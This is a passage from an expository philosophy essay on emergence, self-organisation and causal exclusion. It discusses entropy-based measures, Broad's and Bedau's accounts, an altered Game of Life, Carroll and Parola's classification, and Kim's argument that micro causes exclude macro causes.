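| By letter (A, B) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| By number (A′, B′) | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

If self-organisation is a fall in entropy, the system organises itself under the grouping by letter and disorganises itself under the other two descriptions. Reversing the change reverses the result under all three descriptions.

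The letter and the number are statistically independent in this example, both before and after the change, so their entropies add up to the entropy of the micro state. The letter loses 0.03 bits of entropy and the number gains 0.28, so the micro state gains 0.25. These are different facts about one process, so the three descriptions do not conflict.

Gershenson and Heylighen find the same thing in a simulated swarm. The agents start at rest, scattered over the whole space, so their positions have maximum entropy and their velocities have zero entropy. As they gather, their positions become more alike, which increases order, while their velocities become more varied, which reduces it.

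### When a process can lower entropy

To show that such cases are common, Gershenson and Heylighen turn to Markov processes, in which the present state fixes the probability of each possible next state. One can write these probabilities in a table with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Every row adds up to 1, because the system must go somewhere. The columns need not. A column that adds up to more than 1 belongs to a state that attracts more than its share of transitions, and Gershenson and Heylighen call the total the state's fitness:

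F(s) = Σ P(s′ → s), summed over all states s′

If every column adds up to 1, the process is "doubly stochastic" and its entropy cannot fall from any starting distribution. If any column has a different sum, entropy falls from some starting distributions. Gershenson and Heylighen take such uneven fitness as the necessary and sufficient condition for a process to allow self-organisation, a condition that any system with an attractor meets.

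Under a deterministic rule, each state has exactly one successor, so a state's fitness is the number of states that lead to it. In the Game of Life, an empty grid stays empty and a grid with one living cell becomes empty, so the empty grid has a fitness of at least two. Entropy can fall because different states can have the same successor.

Gershenson and Heylighen give no transition table for their four states, but it is easy to find one that produces the change:

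| From | to a1 | to a2 | to b1 | to b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| a2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| b1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| b2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Every column adds up to 1, so no micro state is fitter than any other and the entropy of the micro state can never fall. But for an observer who records only the letter, the first step takes a system in A to B with probability 0.6 and keeps a system in B there with the same probability. The column for B adds up to 1.2 and the column for A to 0.8, as if the process favoured B.

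If the same table applies for a second step, the probabilities of A and B return to 0.5 each and the entropy of the letter rises back to 1 bit. The first step favoured B only because of how the probability was spread over the micro states within each letter. A coarse description does not in general have a fixed transition table of its own, so one fall in its entropy is weak evidence of a lasting tendency. In the coarse-grainings that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for cellular automata, however, a second rule governs the blocks at every step. Observers can choose how to group the micro states, but they cannot make that grouping follow a stable rule.

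### Emergence as information missing from another scale

Gershenson's account also depends on comparing descriptions. In *Emergence in artificial life* (2022), he defines emergence as information that is absent at one scale and present at another. His 2024 review gives the example of carbon. Someone could know everything about a carbon atom considered on its own and still not know whether it belongs to diamond or graphite. The two materials differ greatly in transparency and conductivity because their atoms are arranged differently.

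What counts as emergent under this definition depends on what the lower-scale description includes. If it includes the position of every atom and the bonds between them, it determines whether the sample is diamond, and the same holds for any macro property that supervenes on the micro facts. The information is absent only from a description that omits the arrangement. If such a description is used, nearly everything that Bedau calls nominally emergent qualifies. Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson (2013), in *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, count the temperature of a gas as emergent because no single molecule has a temperature.

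Gershenson does not count a macro property as emergent if one can fully derive it from a microscopic description. For example, the behaviour of individual drivers is enough to derive the flow of traffic on a nearly empty road. If "derive" included derivation by simulation, this would exclude everything in the Game of Life, yet gliders are among his examples of emergence. His statements fit together better if he means derivation without running the system, which would bring his view close to Bedau's.

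### The measures E, S and C

To measure emergence, Gershenson and his colleagues use entropy again. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, was looking for a measure of how much information a process produces, and he proved that only the entropy formula meets three natural requirements. Fernández and colleagues reason that emergence is the production of new information, so Shannon's formula should measure that too. For a process with n possible outcomes, the three measures are:

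- emergence, E = −(1/log₂ n) Σ p log₂ p
- self-organisation, S = 1 − E
- complexity, C = 4ES

Dividing by log₂ n keeps E between 0 and 1, and the factor of 4 does the same for C. E is 1 when all outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one outcome is certain. C is highest when E and S are both one half, because Gershenson thinks of complexity as a balance between change and order.

Gershenson and Fernández (2012), in *Complexity and Information*, define emergence as the information that comes out of a process divided by the information that goes in, and self-organisation as the input minus the output. A completely random input has the value 1, so in that case emergence equals the output and self-organisation equals 1 minus the output.

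Emergence and self-organisation are therefore opposites in this scheme, although people usually find them together. Gershenson and Fernández grant that this sounds wrong, but reply that familiar examples, such as flocks, have moderate amounts of both, and that the difference is clear only at the extremes.

A coin is the simplest test. With a fair coin, each outcome has a probability of one half, so E = 1, S = 0 and C = 0. For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time,

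E = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47

which makes S about 0.53 and C about 0.996. A coin that lands heads 89 per cent of the time reaches almost exactly the maximum complexity of 1.

These scores are odd if C is meant to measure complexity in Gershenson's sense, since he calls a system complex when interactions make its components hard to separate. Successive tosses do not interact, and we can study each one without the others. The high value of C shows only that the outcomes are neither constant nor evenly mixed. Similarly, the fair coin's top score for emergence means that past tosses do not help predict the next one.

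Gershenson and Fernández recommend calculating the measures at several scales, which removes one problem. The sequence 10101010 is perfectly regular, but it has E = 1 because it contains equal numbers of ones and zeros. Reading the digits in pairs and writing each pair as one base-four digit turns the sequence into 2222, and E falls to 0. The different scales do not help with the biased coin, because its tosses are independent. A long record gives the same values of E, S and C whether one reads the tosses singly, in pairs or in blocks of eight.

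The measures are more informative in systems whose parts are known to interact. Gershenson and Fernández tested them on random Boolean networks, in which each node is on or off and a randomly chosen rule sets its next state from the states of K other nodes. They ran 1,000 networks for 1,000 steps, then recorded each node for another 1,000. Most nodes froze and S was high when K was low, while most nodes kept changing and E was high when K was high. C peaked when K was between 2 and 3, where earlier work had located the transition from ordered to chaotic behaviour. So C can help to compare networks, although a high value does not show that a system is a network.

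S has the same limitation. In the cellular automaton Rule 0, every cell turns off at the first step whatever its neighbours are doing. Rule 0 gets the maximum score for self-organisation, although no cell affects another. Gershenson accepts that S cannot determine whether a system is self-organising, and says its purpose is to compare levels of organisation within a given context.

### Measuring dependence instead

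Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Self-Organisation*, object to entropy as a measure on similar grounds. They describe a group of unconnected oscillators with friction, such as pendulums, which start with random positions and speeds and all come to rest. The entropy of the group falls to zero, but nobody would say the pendulums had organised themselves, because they never interact.

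Rosas and colleagues propose measuring how much the parts come to depend on one another. Two fair coins tossed separately have a joint entropy of 2 bits. If both coins get stuck on heads, the entropy falls to zero and neither coin carries any information about the other. If the coins instead always match each other, the joint entropy falls to 1 bit, while each coin remains as random as before. Only the second change creates structure across the pair. Dependence can also come from a common outside cause, as when a red light stops a whole line of cars, so Rosas and colleagues also require that nothing outside the system guides it.

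Shalizi and his co-authors offer another alternative in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*. They define self-organisation as a rise in complexity, meaning the amount of information about a system's past needed to predict its future as well as possible. By this standard, any coin has zero complexity, because earlier tosses don't help predict later ones. Gershenson and Fernández consider this measure more suitable than theirs for studying how systems organise themselves, but they also write that their C behaves much like it and is easier to calculate. The two measures give different results for the biased coin, which has a C of 0.996 despite having no complexity in Shalizi's sense.

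### Whether interactions create information

Gershenson (2011), in *The Implications of Interactions for Science and Philosophy*, also argues that interactions generate information that is in neither the laws governing a system nor its initial conditions. He illustrates this with a run of the Game of Life from a random start. Stable patterns formed, later activity destroyed some of them, and the grid did not settle until about step 1,416. He infers that even a complete list of the laws of physics would not let anyone deduce life or meaning.

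If information means entropy, as it does in his own measures, the claim is false for every deterministic system with discrete states. Rosas and colleagues explain that each state in such a system has exactly one successor, so two possibilities can merge into one, but one can never split into two. Uncertainty about the complete micro state can therefore never rise. For a person who knows the rule and the exact starting pattern, the entropy is zero at the start and at every later step.

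Measuring information by the length of the shortest program that produces a state does not support the claim either. Running a deterministic system adds hardly anything to that length, as with the slime in 2-2 Life. If the rule involves chance, new information does appear, but it does not come from interactions, since tossing coins that never affect one another also produces it.

Gershenson and Fernández name the cellular automaton rule 30 as the case of maximum emergence, although it is deterministic. Starting from a single cell that is on, it can produce patterns that look random. It scores this high because they calculate their scores from the record of each cell taken separately. Someone who watches only one cell sees something like a series of coin tosses, even though anyone who knows the rule and the whole starting row has no uncertainty about that cell.

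So new information can appear in a description that omits something. The four states from the earlier example show how, this time under a deterministic rule. Suppose a2 and b1 change places at each step, while a1 and b2 stay the same. An observer knows that the system is in A but not whether it is in a1 or a2, which are equally likely. The letter has an entropy of 0 and the micro state has an entropy of 1 bit. One step later, the system is in a1 or b1, so the letter and the micro state each have an entropy of 1 bit. The observer's initial uncertainty about the number has become uncertainty about the letter.

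The entropy of the letter rises because the next letter depends on the number as well as the present letter. If it depended only on the present letter, the entropy could not rise under a deterministic rule. Similarly, a driver's speed a minute from now depends on the positions of other cars, which a record of that driver alone would not include. Gershenson is right that studying parts in isolation misses information about their future, but the micro facts contain that information because they include the other parts and the rule by which they interact.

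The other surviving reading concerns computational work. Gershenson relies on it when he explains the supposed novelty by computational irreducibility. On this reading, a simulation produces an answer that was already fixed but not yet available. Entropy is a poor measure of this work because it stays at zero throughout a run from a known start. The physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is roughly the time a very short program needs to produce an object, is more suitable. Gershenson and Fernández list its relation to their own measures as a question for later research.

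Neither reading conflicts with micro-determination. In a deterministic system, the complete starting state and the rule fix what happens next, so interactions add no information to that state, and no macro pattern is needed to determine the outcome. Gershenson writes that emergent properties have causal influence, but his argument gives no reason to think that flocks or gliders contribute anything beyond what their parts do. It does support his weaker conclusion that nobody should expect to understand such systems by studying the parts one by one.

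### Usefulness and objectivity

Gershenson's notion of emergence and Bedau's weak emergence each cover cases that the other leaves out, although Gershenson says that his is broader and that Bedau's requires only computational irreducibility. A series of fair coin tosses has the highest possible E, but it is not weakly emergent, because Bedau includes chance outcomes among the micro facts and so nobody has to derive the series by simulation. The end of the R pentomino's growth is Bedau's central example of weak emergence, but most of the grid is by then still or repeats every two steps, so a record of the cells from that point on has an E near zero when the steps are read in pairs.

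Bedau and Gershenson also disagree about whether emergence depends on an observer. For Bedau, whether one can derive a macro property without simulation has the same answer for every possible reasoner. Gershenson doubts that anyone can settle whether emergence "really exists" apart from an observer, and asks instead when it is useful to call something emergent. He compares scales to frames of reference in physics. A train passenger can be at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the ground, and neither description is more real than the other.

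The comparison supports only a limited subjectivity. Once someone has chosen a frame of reference, the passenger's speed is not a matter of opinion. Likewise, once someone has chosen a grouping and the probabilities are fixed, the change in entropy is determined. Gershenson accepts this, and writes that people can be objective about emergence after they have agreed on a context. This leaves open whether anything in the world makes one grouping better than another.

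Gershenson and Heylighen suggest choosing the description that makes prediction easiest, and they propose making this precise by minimising the average uncertainty about the next state given the present one. This is not enough by itself, because putting all the states into a single macro state removes all uncertainty but gives no information about the system. Under a deterministic rule, the complete micro description also leaves no uncertainty about the next state, so it would do equally well however unwieldy it was. A workable criterion has to weigh how much a description predicts against how much information it needs, as Shalizi's work does. *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* argues that the least information needed for the best prediction is a characteristic of the system itself and not only of someone's model of it.

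A choice made for a purpose can therefore still be judged by facts that do not depend on that purpose. A traffic engineer groups cars into jams because she wants to reduce delays, but the cars and their drivers determine whether that grouping helps her predict where the next delay will be.

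## Strong emergence: causal powers the parts do not have

In weak emergence and self-organisation, the parts produce all the effects. A strongly emergent property would produce some effects itself, so the micro-only thesis would be false if any real system had one. But philosophers define strong emergence in at least three ways, and not all of these definitions imply that the thesis is false.

### Three definitions

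According to Bedau, a strongly emergent property supervenes on the micro facts but has irreducible causal powers, so the combined powers of the parts would not explain what it can do. Such powers are brute, meaning that certain kinds of whole have them for no further reason. Symons (2018) points out in *Brute Facts about Emergence* that such brute facts violate the principle that everything has an explanation.

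*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. Gliders are not strongly emergent by this definition, because anyone with the rule and the starting position can work out where they will form, given enough time. The definition does not mention causal powers, so a feeling with no effects could satisfy it but could not satisfy Bedau's definition.

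A phenomenon can be hard to predict without being strongly emergent in either sense. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, argues that some macro properties of the Game of Life should count as strongly emergent because nobody can build a model that predicts them from the micro level in advance. But running the rule produces these properties, and they have no powers beyond those of the cells. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, start from undecidability. Their argument is harder to dismiss because some facts about patterns may have no finite derivation. However, Chalmers allows his ideal reasoner to know every low-level fact throughout space and time, and the complete history of the cells determines whether a pattern ever settles.

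Jessica Wilson defines emergence by comparing a property's powers with those of its physical base. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strongly emergent property has at least one fundamentally new power that its base lacks, while a weakly emergent property has only some of its base's powers. Thirst, for example, can make a person reach for a glass. The underlying brain state can do that too, but it can also have many other effects that depend on its exact details. If the person's neurons had been in a slightly different state, the person would still have been thirsty and reached for the glass.

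Wilson's weak emergence is therefore different from Bedau's. Under Spreading Life, a formula shows when a pattern will have more than a thousand living cells, so this property isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. It could be in Wilson's, because many arrangements share the property and it has only the powers they have in common. The exact arrangement of the cells at step 1,103 of the R pentomino's history is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense but not in Wilson's. Nobody knows how to derive it without simulation, but it has all the powers of the cells' states, not just some of them.

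Wilson also gives "new" a more precise meaning than "irreducible" by defining it relative to a list of fundamental interactions. If the list is gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces, a power is new when those four could not produce it.

### Broad and the chemists

Broad (1925) gave the classic statement of the doctrine in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. He considered a whole made up of parts A, B and C in some relation R. Its characteristic properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts "in isolation or in other wholes" of a different form.

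The words about other wholes are essential, because knowledge of the parts in isolation is never enough. Even if we know how fast each of two taps fills a tank, the two together may not deliver the sum. They may share a pipe, or one may run hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes on mixing. We also need a law of composition, which people learn by studying other combinations. In mechanics one simple law, the vector sum of forces, had worked for every kind of system, so someone who had never seen a clock could predict how one would behave from a description of its springs and wheels.

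Chemistry seemed to have no such law. Chemists could learn the properties of silver chloride only by examining it, not by studying silver, chlorine or their other compounds. Broad called the law that connects the compound with its elements "unique and ultimate". He nevertheless accepted that silver and chlorine in the right arrangement always have the properties of silver chloride, and that nothing else does. He thus held that the properties of the whole supervene on the parts and their arrangement, but that no one could deduce the whole from the parts.

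Two years later, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied quantum mechanics to two hydrogen atoms. Using the same equation and electrical forces that already accounted for a single atom, they found that the pair has less energy close together than far apart, which is why the atoms bond. Broad had thought this kind of deduction unavailable in chemistry. He had presented his view of compounds as true "so far as we know", and according to the encyclopedia article *Emergence*, he admitted that a successful reduction would refute it.

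In a 1992 history of the British emergentists, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin attributed much of the movement's decline to such discoveries. He considered the doctrine coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his point that physicists can put any forces or energies into the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, including a force that appears only when many particles stand in a particular arrangement. He objected that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" that any such force exists.

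### A Game of Life with an exception

It is easy to write a law of this kind for the Game of Life. Like a single two-by-two block of living cells, a lattice of such blocks with one dead cell between each block and the next never changes. Part of it looks like this:

```
# # . # # . # #
# # . # # . # #
. . . . . . . .
# # . # # . # #
# # . # # . # #
```

Each living cell has three living neighbours, so it survives. Each dead cell between the blocks has four, so it stays dead.

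Suppose that Conway's rule has one exception. A dead cell with exactly four living neighbours comes alive if it lies inside a complete lattice of 100 by 100 blocks. Such a lattice is 299 cells wide and contains 49,401 dead cells. All of them come alive at the next step, which turns the lattice into a solid square. Since there is no longer a lattice, Conway's rule applies again. Every cell of the square except the four at its corners dies of overcrowding, and new cells come alive just outside its edges.

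Scientists who studied only small patterns in this world would confirm Conway's rule every time. They would see a lattice of 99 by 99 blocks stay the same forever. A dead cell in that lattice has the same immediate surroundings as a dead cell in the larger one, so no rule about a cell and its eight neighbours can predict both outcomes. The exception also breaks the Game of Life's speed limit of one cell per step. If someone removes a living cell from one corner of the large lattice, a dead cell as far as 298 cells away fails to come alive at the next step.

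The example separates three versions of micro-determination:

- The states of the cells fix every macro property at the same moment. This holds, since two grids with the same living cells contain the same lattices.
- The states of the cells and the complete rule, including the exception, fix every later state. This also holds.
- The states of the cells fix every later state through a rule that treats each cell alike, whatever larger pattern it belongs to. This fails.

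The third version corresponds to what Broad called mechanism, which *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925) describes as the view that each particle obeys one elementary law, however complex the collection it belongs to. Strong emergence in Broad's sense contradicts this view but is compatible with the first two versions. Causal closure also holds, because the earlier states of the 89,401 cells in the square are sufficient for every dead cell inside it to come alive.

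### Who has the power

It is less clear whether causal fundamentalism still holds, because one can say that each cell always had the power to come alive inside such a lattice, even when it was outside one. On this view, only the cells have causal power. Philosophers call this the collapse objection, because the supposed emergence collapses into an unusual fact about the parts.

Broad described the same choice. One can count the tendency to form silver chloride among silver's properties and accept that nobody knows all of them until silver reacts with chlorine, or one can reserve the word "property" for what silver does when it is not reacting with anything. He thought the two descriptions were equivalent in practice. Chalmers agrees that one could rewrite a law about large configurations as a very complicated low-level law, but he thinks the important point is that the ordinary low-level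 laws would still be incomplete. He treats this as an intermediate kind of emergence, weaker than the kind he attributes to consciousness but still radical.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong reply that an explanation in purely micro terms would be complex and disunified. In the altered Game of Life, it would have to list the states of 89,401 cells, which matter only because together they form a lattice. This is a good reason to state the law in terms of lattices, but a weaker reason to think the lattice has a power the cells lack, since the law makes the same predictions whether it is stated in terms of cells or lattices.

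*Emergence's Collapse Problem* replies instead that some of the deductions needed to trace emergent powers to the parts would take longer than the age of the universe. But this makes strong emergence depend on the length of calculations, which is what weak emergence was meant to describe. Wilson's definition handles the case better because the power is new relative to Conway's rule, whether it belongs to the lattice or to the cells.

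### A classification by dynamics

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, avoid talk of powers altogether. They compare theories by the states each one allows and the rule by which those states change. In the basic case, many micro states correspond to one macro state, and the macro theory meets the same condition as Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grainings: it makes no difference whether one summarises before or after running the system. Carroll and Parola distinguish four types of emergence:

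| Type | Relation between the levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The micro theory need not divide the system into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1, local | Each macro object consists of a particular local group of micro parts | Fluids from molecules, gliders from cells |
| 2, nonlocal | Macro objects or their interactions depend on widely scattered micro parts | A treaty between states |
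| 3, augmented | The macro theory has variables that the micro state does not fix | Consciousness, on some theories |

They divide the local type by how long the instructions are for getting from the micro level to the macro level. A short formula gives a planet's centre of mass, but defining a glider requires spelling out the states of its cells. The first three types are weak emergence in the usual sense.

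The nonlocal type allows a micro part to change according to a law with three terms:

next state of a part = effect of its own state + effect of its neighbours + σ × extra effect

The factor σ depends on the state of the whole system. It is zero in experiments on a few particles but can be non-zero in special large arrangements. In the altered Game of Life, σ is one for dead cells inside a complete lattice and zero everywhere else. Carroll and Parola classify such laws as weak emergence because the micro states determine everything, and they call the apparent influence of the whole "counterfeit downward causation". Broad would have called the same laws emergent, because nobody could learn them by studying other wholes.

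In the augmented type, the extra effect also depends on variables that the micro state does not determine. Suppose that every large lattice is either red or blue, that the states of its cells do not determine its colour, and that only red lattices fill in. Two lattices could then match in every cell but have different futures. All three versions of micro-determination would fail, and so would causal closure.

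The augmented type, which Carroll and Parola say corresponds to strong emergence as people usually understand it, goes further than Bedau's and Broad's accounts. Both accounts require the emergent property to depend completely on the parts, but the lattice's colour does not depend completely on its cells. The classification has no separate category for a property that the parts fix but that has powers of its own, because it compares only states and dynamics, and these are the same whether the power belongs to the lattice or to its cells.

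### Whether strong emergence is idle

Bedau argues that there is no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science. He says nearly every attempt to provide such evidence returns to a single "moribund" example, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's account of consciousness from the 1960s. He also argues that strong emergence "starts where scientific explanation ends", because its powers would be brute and so could not explain much even if they existed.

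The second complaint is weaker than it looks, because every science takes some laws as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists added electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force when existing laws proved insufficient. Scientists in the altered Game of Life could use the exception to explain why large lattices vanish and small ones last. They could not explain the exception itself, just as they could not explain Conway's rule.

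The remaining objection to strong emergence is the lack of evidence for it. Bedau grants that causal fundamentalism is not a necessary truth, and that people should accept strong emergence if the evidence is good enough. Defenders of strong emergence mostly appeal to consciousness, molecular structure and the influence of context.

### Consciousness

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain could apparently still not deduce what it is like to see red, and that there seems to be no contradiction in the idea of a world physically identical to ours but without any experience. He concludes that brain states determine experiences only through additional basic laws of nature. Broad had reached a similar view. The encyclopedia article *Emergence* describes his "mathematical archangel",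 who knows the whole structure of the physical world and can do any calculation, but still could not predict qualities such as the look of blue.

These arguments depend on intuitions about what an ideal reasoner could deduce. Watson (2013), in *Emergence and Cosmic Hermeneutics*, defends emergentism about the mind but doubts that such considerations alone can settle where the divisions in nature lie. Bedau allows that consciousness may be strongly emergent, but also that it may resist explanation only because of our ignorance.

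Even if the arguments succeed, they do not show that experience has physical effects. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour and says he does not know whether emergent behaviour exists. If experiences have no physical effects, causal closure holds, and the best-known case for strong emergence does not support the claim that wholes cause changes in their parts.

If experiences have physical effects of their own, some particles in the brain must behave differently from what physics predicts. Carroll and Parola accept that this is possible in principle, because particle experiments usually involve only a few particles. But quantum field theory, the current theory of particles and forces, also makes definite predictions for electrons in a brain, and Carroll and Parola see no reason within physics to expect those predictions to fail.

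Recent papers still disagree. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, holds that life, mind and society are puzzling because they are unusually complex, not because they break with physicalism. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which discusses AI systems that seem conscious, agrees that every form of emergence science understands is weak, but argues that consciousness would need the strong kind. Its reason is essentially Chalmers's: physical science describes only structure and function, and no such description explains why there is any experience. Neither paper offers a new observation that would settle the question.

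Chalmers thinks emergent behaviour is most likely to be found in quantum measurement. On some interpretations, a measurement makes a quantum state jump in a way that the Schrödinger equation does not allow, and what counts as a measurement may depend on large-scale conditions. In *Quantum Processes Under Epistemic Constraints*, Premkumar Immanuel (2026) leaves quantum theory unchanged and separately assumes that experiments have definite results on which all observers agree. If nobody can derive this from quantum theory, it could be strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense without any new force. Rival interpretations disagree about whether anyone can derive it.

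### Molecules and their surroundings

The philosopher Robin Hendry argues that the structure of molecules may be strongly emergent. His main examples are isomers, which have the same atoms in different arrangements. Acetone and propionaldehyde, which Broad also mentioned, each have three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but they behave very differently. A full quantum description of either molecule includes the same nuclei, electrons and electrical forces.

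That fact alone does not show strong emergence any more than the difference between diamond and graphite does, because the micro facts include how the parts are arranged. Hendry's harder argument is that the exact stationary states of an isolated molecule are too symmetrical to have the definite shape that chemists attribute to it. In practice, chemists supply the shape by fixing the positions of the nuclei before calculating what the electrons do.

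Eric Scerri, also a philosopher of chemistry, replies that a molecule's interactions with its environment may help determine its structure. If so, the relevant micro-level facts include facts about particles outside the molecule, and no new power is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the details of this reply depend on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics, and it treats the question as unresolved.

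Surroundings are also central to contextual emergence. On this view, the lower level supplies necessary but not sufficient conditions for the higher-level property, and a wider context supplies the rest. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) argues that context produces strong emergence in both fields. An electron, for example, moves differently in a crystal than in empty space, but the difference follows from the forces exerted by the crystal's atoms. Likewise, what happens to a cell inside a glider follows from Conway's rule. Context would show strong emergence only if the laws learned from simpler cases gave the wrong prediction even with complete information about the part and its surroundings.

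According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Cartwright argues that physicists establish fundamental laws in small, shielded systems, and that their success there gives little reason to think the laws govern everything. She would be right in the altered Game of Life. But the actual laws have explained chemical bonds and much else outside the conditions in which physicists first tested them. This is evidence that they extend well beyond the laboratory, though not that they have no exceptions.

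### What would count as evidence

In the altered Game of Life, the decisive experiment would be to build larger and larger lattices until one behaved differently. The equivalent experiment in physics would need a system large enough to have new macro properties but simple enough that its behaviour could be calculated from laws tested on a few particles. In his 2026 review *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie recommends studying emergence in solids and other condensed matter because they meet both requirements, whereas brains and economies do not.

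Evidence for strong emergence would be a discrepancy between prediction and observation that remained as the calculations improved, appeared only in certain arrangements of the parts, and could not be explained by an overlooked particle or by a force that also acts in small systems. A failure to predict the system's behavior would not be enough, because such failures are to be expected under weak emergence too. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physicists already knew the laws behind the whole of chemistry, but that the resulting equations were too complicated to solve.

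## The argument that micro causes leave no work for macro causes

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that a macro property either reduces to micro properties or causes nothing. He concluded that there is no stable middle position in which a macro property is a real cause even though micro facts determine everything it does. People who say that a traffic jam slows cars usually want this middle position, and rarely mean that the jam has powers its cars lack. Kim set out the argument in *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999) and again in *Emergence* (2006). His main examples are minds and brains, but the reasoning applies to any macro property that supervenes on micro facts.

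### The premises

Stage one concerns a macro property that brings about another macro property, as when one traffic jam causes a second jam further back.

1. A macro property M causes a later macro property M*.
2. M* supervenes on the micro facts, so it occurs together with some micro base P*, which guarantees M* whatever happened earlier.
3. Therefore M can cause M* only by causing P*.

One of Kim's examples is a sculptor working on a block of marble. She can make it beautiful only by giving it the right physical properties, such as its shape and texture. If Kim is right, all macro causation requires downward causation. Stage two is an argument against downward causation:

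4. Closure: P* has a sufficient cause, P, among earlier micro events.
5. Distinctness: M is not identical with P.
6. No overdetermination: M and P do not both cause P* in the way that two assassins who fire at the same moment both kill their victim.
7. Exclusion: an event has no more than one sufficient cause at any given time, unless it is overdetermined.
8. Therefore M does not cause P*, and so it does not cause M* either.

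In the 1999 and 2006 papers, Kim argues that P causes P* without using closure. M has a micro base, P. Since P suffices for M and M suffices for P*, P suffices for P* and qualifies as its cause. Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, calls this the direct argument and shows that it faces a dilemma. If a cause is simply whatever suffices for an effect under the laws of nature, then P also causes M, so M is a link in a causal chain from P to P*, and Kim does not intend exclusion to apply to chains. If causing something takes more than sufficing for it, P may suffice for P* without causing it.

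Corry supports the second half of the dilemma with an experiment in which an uneven magnetic field splits a beam of particles in two if they have spin ½, as electrons do. Only electrons and their antiparticles have a rest mass of 0.511 MeV, and all of them have spin ½, so having that mass also suffices for the beam to split. If the mass and the spin both count as causes, exclusion is false. Most people would say that the spin splits the beam and the mass merely accompanies the spin, but then a property can suffice for an effect without causing it.

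The version with closure, which Kim used in later work, avoids this difficulty because one of its premises is that P* has a micro cause, which is a safe assumption in the Game of Life.

### A glider gun and a cell in its line of fire

Suppose the grid is empty except for a glider gun, and cell C lies thirty cells away along the diagonal on which the gun fires. C is dead at step 199 and comes alive at step 200, when a glider arrives. Bedau would say that the gun caused C to come alive.

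The claim is plausible only if M is more specific than being a gun, because most guns would have missed C or reached it at a different step. We can take M to be the property of being a gun with this aim and timing.

Stage one applies to the glider. The gun can produce a glider only by bringing the glider's five cells to life. Stage one isn't needed for C, because a single cell coming alive is already a micro event.

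Stage two starts from the fact that influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so the state of C at step 200 depends only on the cells that were within 200 cells of it at step 0. The states of those 401 × 401 = 160,801 cells are together a sufficient cause of C's coming alive. Having exactly this arrangement of cells is not the same property as being a gun with this aim and timing, because a different arrangement could have had the same aim and timing. C's coming alive also does not seem to have two separate sufficient causes, as a man's death does when two bullets hit him at once and either would have killed him. By exclusion, the gun did not cause C to come alive.

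Exclusion applies only to causes that occur at the same time, so it can apply to the gun and its cells, which are both present at step 0. It does not apply between the cells at step 0 and C's three living neighbours at step 199, which were also part of a sufficient cause but came later in the same causal chain.

### The premise that does the excluding

Closure does not limit the number of causes, so someone who accepts the first six steps can consistently hold that the gun and the cells both caused C to come alive. Exclusion is the premise that rules out a macro cause when there is a sufficient micro cause, and it implies the micro-only thesis only together with distinctness and the denial of overdetermination.

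According to Corry, Kim treats exclusion as true by definition and gives little argument for it. *The Exclusion Problem Reconsidered* (2023) asks why anyone should think that a physical cause excludes a mental one. Kim's usual metaphor is that the micro cause does all the causal work and leaves none for the macro cause. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, replies that causal work is not a quantity that can be added up. If there are causal laws at several levels, each can specify a sufficient cause of the same event without implying that more work is being done than there is to do.

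Exclusion is also false on some accounts of causation. If a cause is simply something without which the effect would not have happened, one cause does not exclude another. For example, a match would not have lit without being struck, or without oxygen. Corry reports Kim's reply that he means a stronger kind of cause, one that produces its effect. *Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism* defends the core of Kim's argument but holds that it depends on a theory of causal powers that Kim does not acknowledge.

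Philosophers have also attacked other premises. Some deny that macro causes are distinct from micro causes and identify the two. Others say a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect, and a few doubt that fundamental physics contains causes.

### Whether two causes are one too many

Kim wrote in 2006 that if M remains a cause alongside P, every case of downward causation is a case of overdetermination, which he found highly implausible. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, denies that this follows. She uses a test from her earlier paper *Why the exclusion problem seems intractable* (2003). Two assassins overdetermine a death only if both of these statements are true:

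- If the first had fired and the second had not, the victim would still have died.
- If the second had fired and the first had not, the victim would still have died.

Neither statement may be true merely because the situation it describes is impossible. Bennett offers the test as a necessary condition for overdetermination, and it separates that case from others that people might confuse with it:

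| Relation between A and B | A without B: does the effect still occur? | B without A: does the effect still occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is a cause | yes | no |
| They are joint causes, each needing the other | no | no |
| They are the same event | impossible situation | impossible situation |
| They overdetermine the effect | yes | yes |

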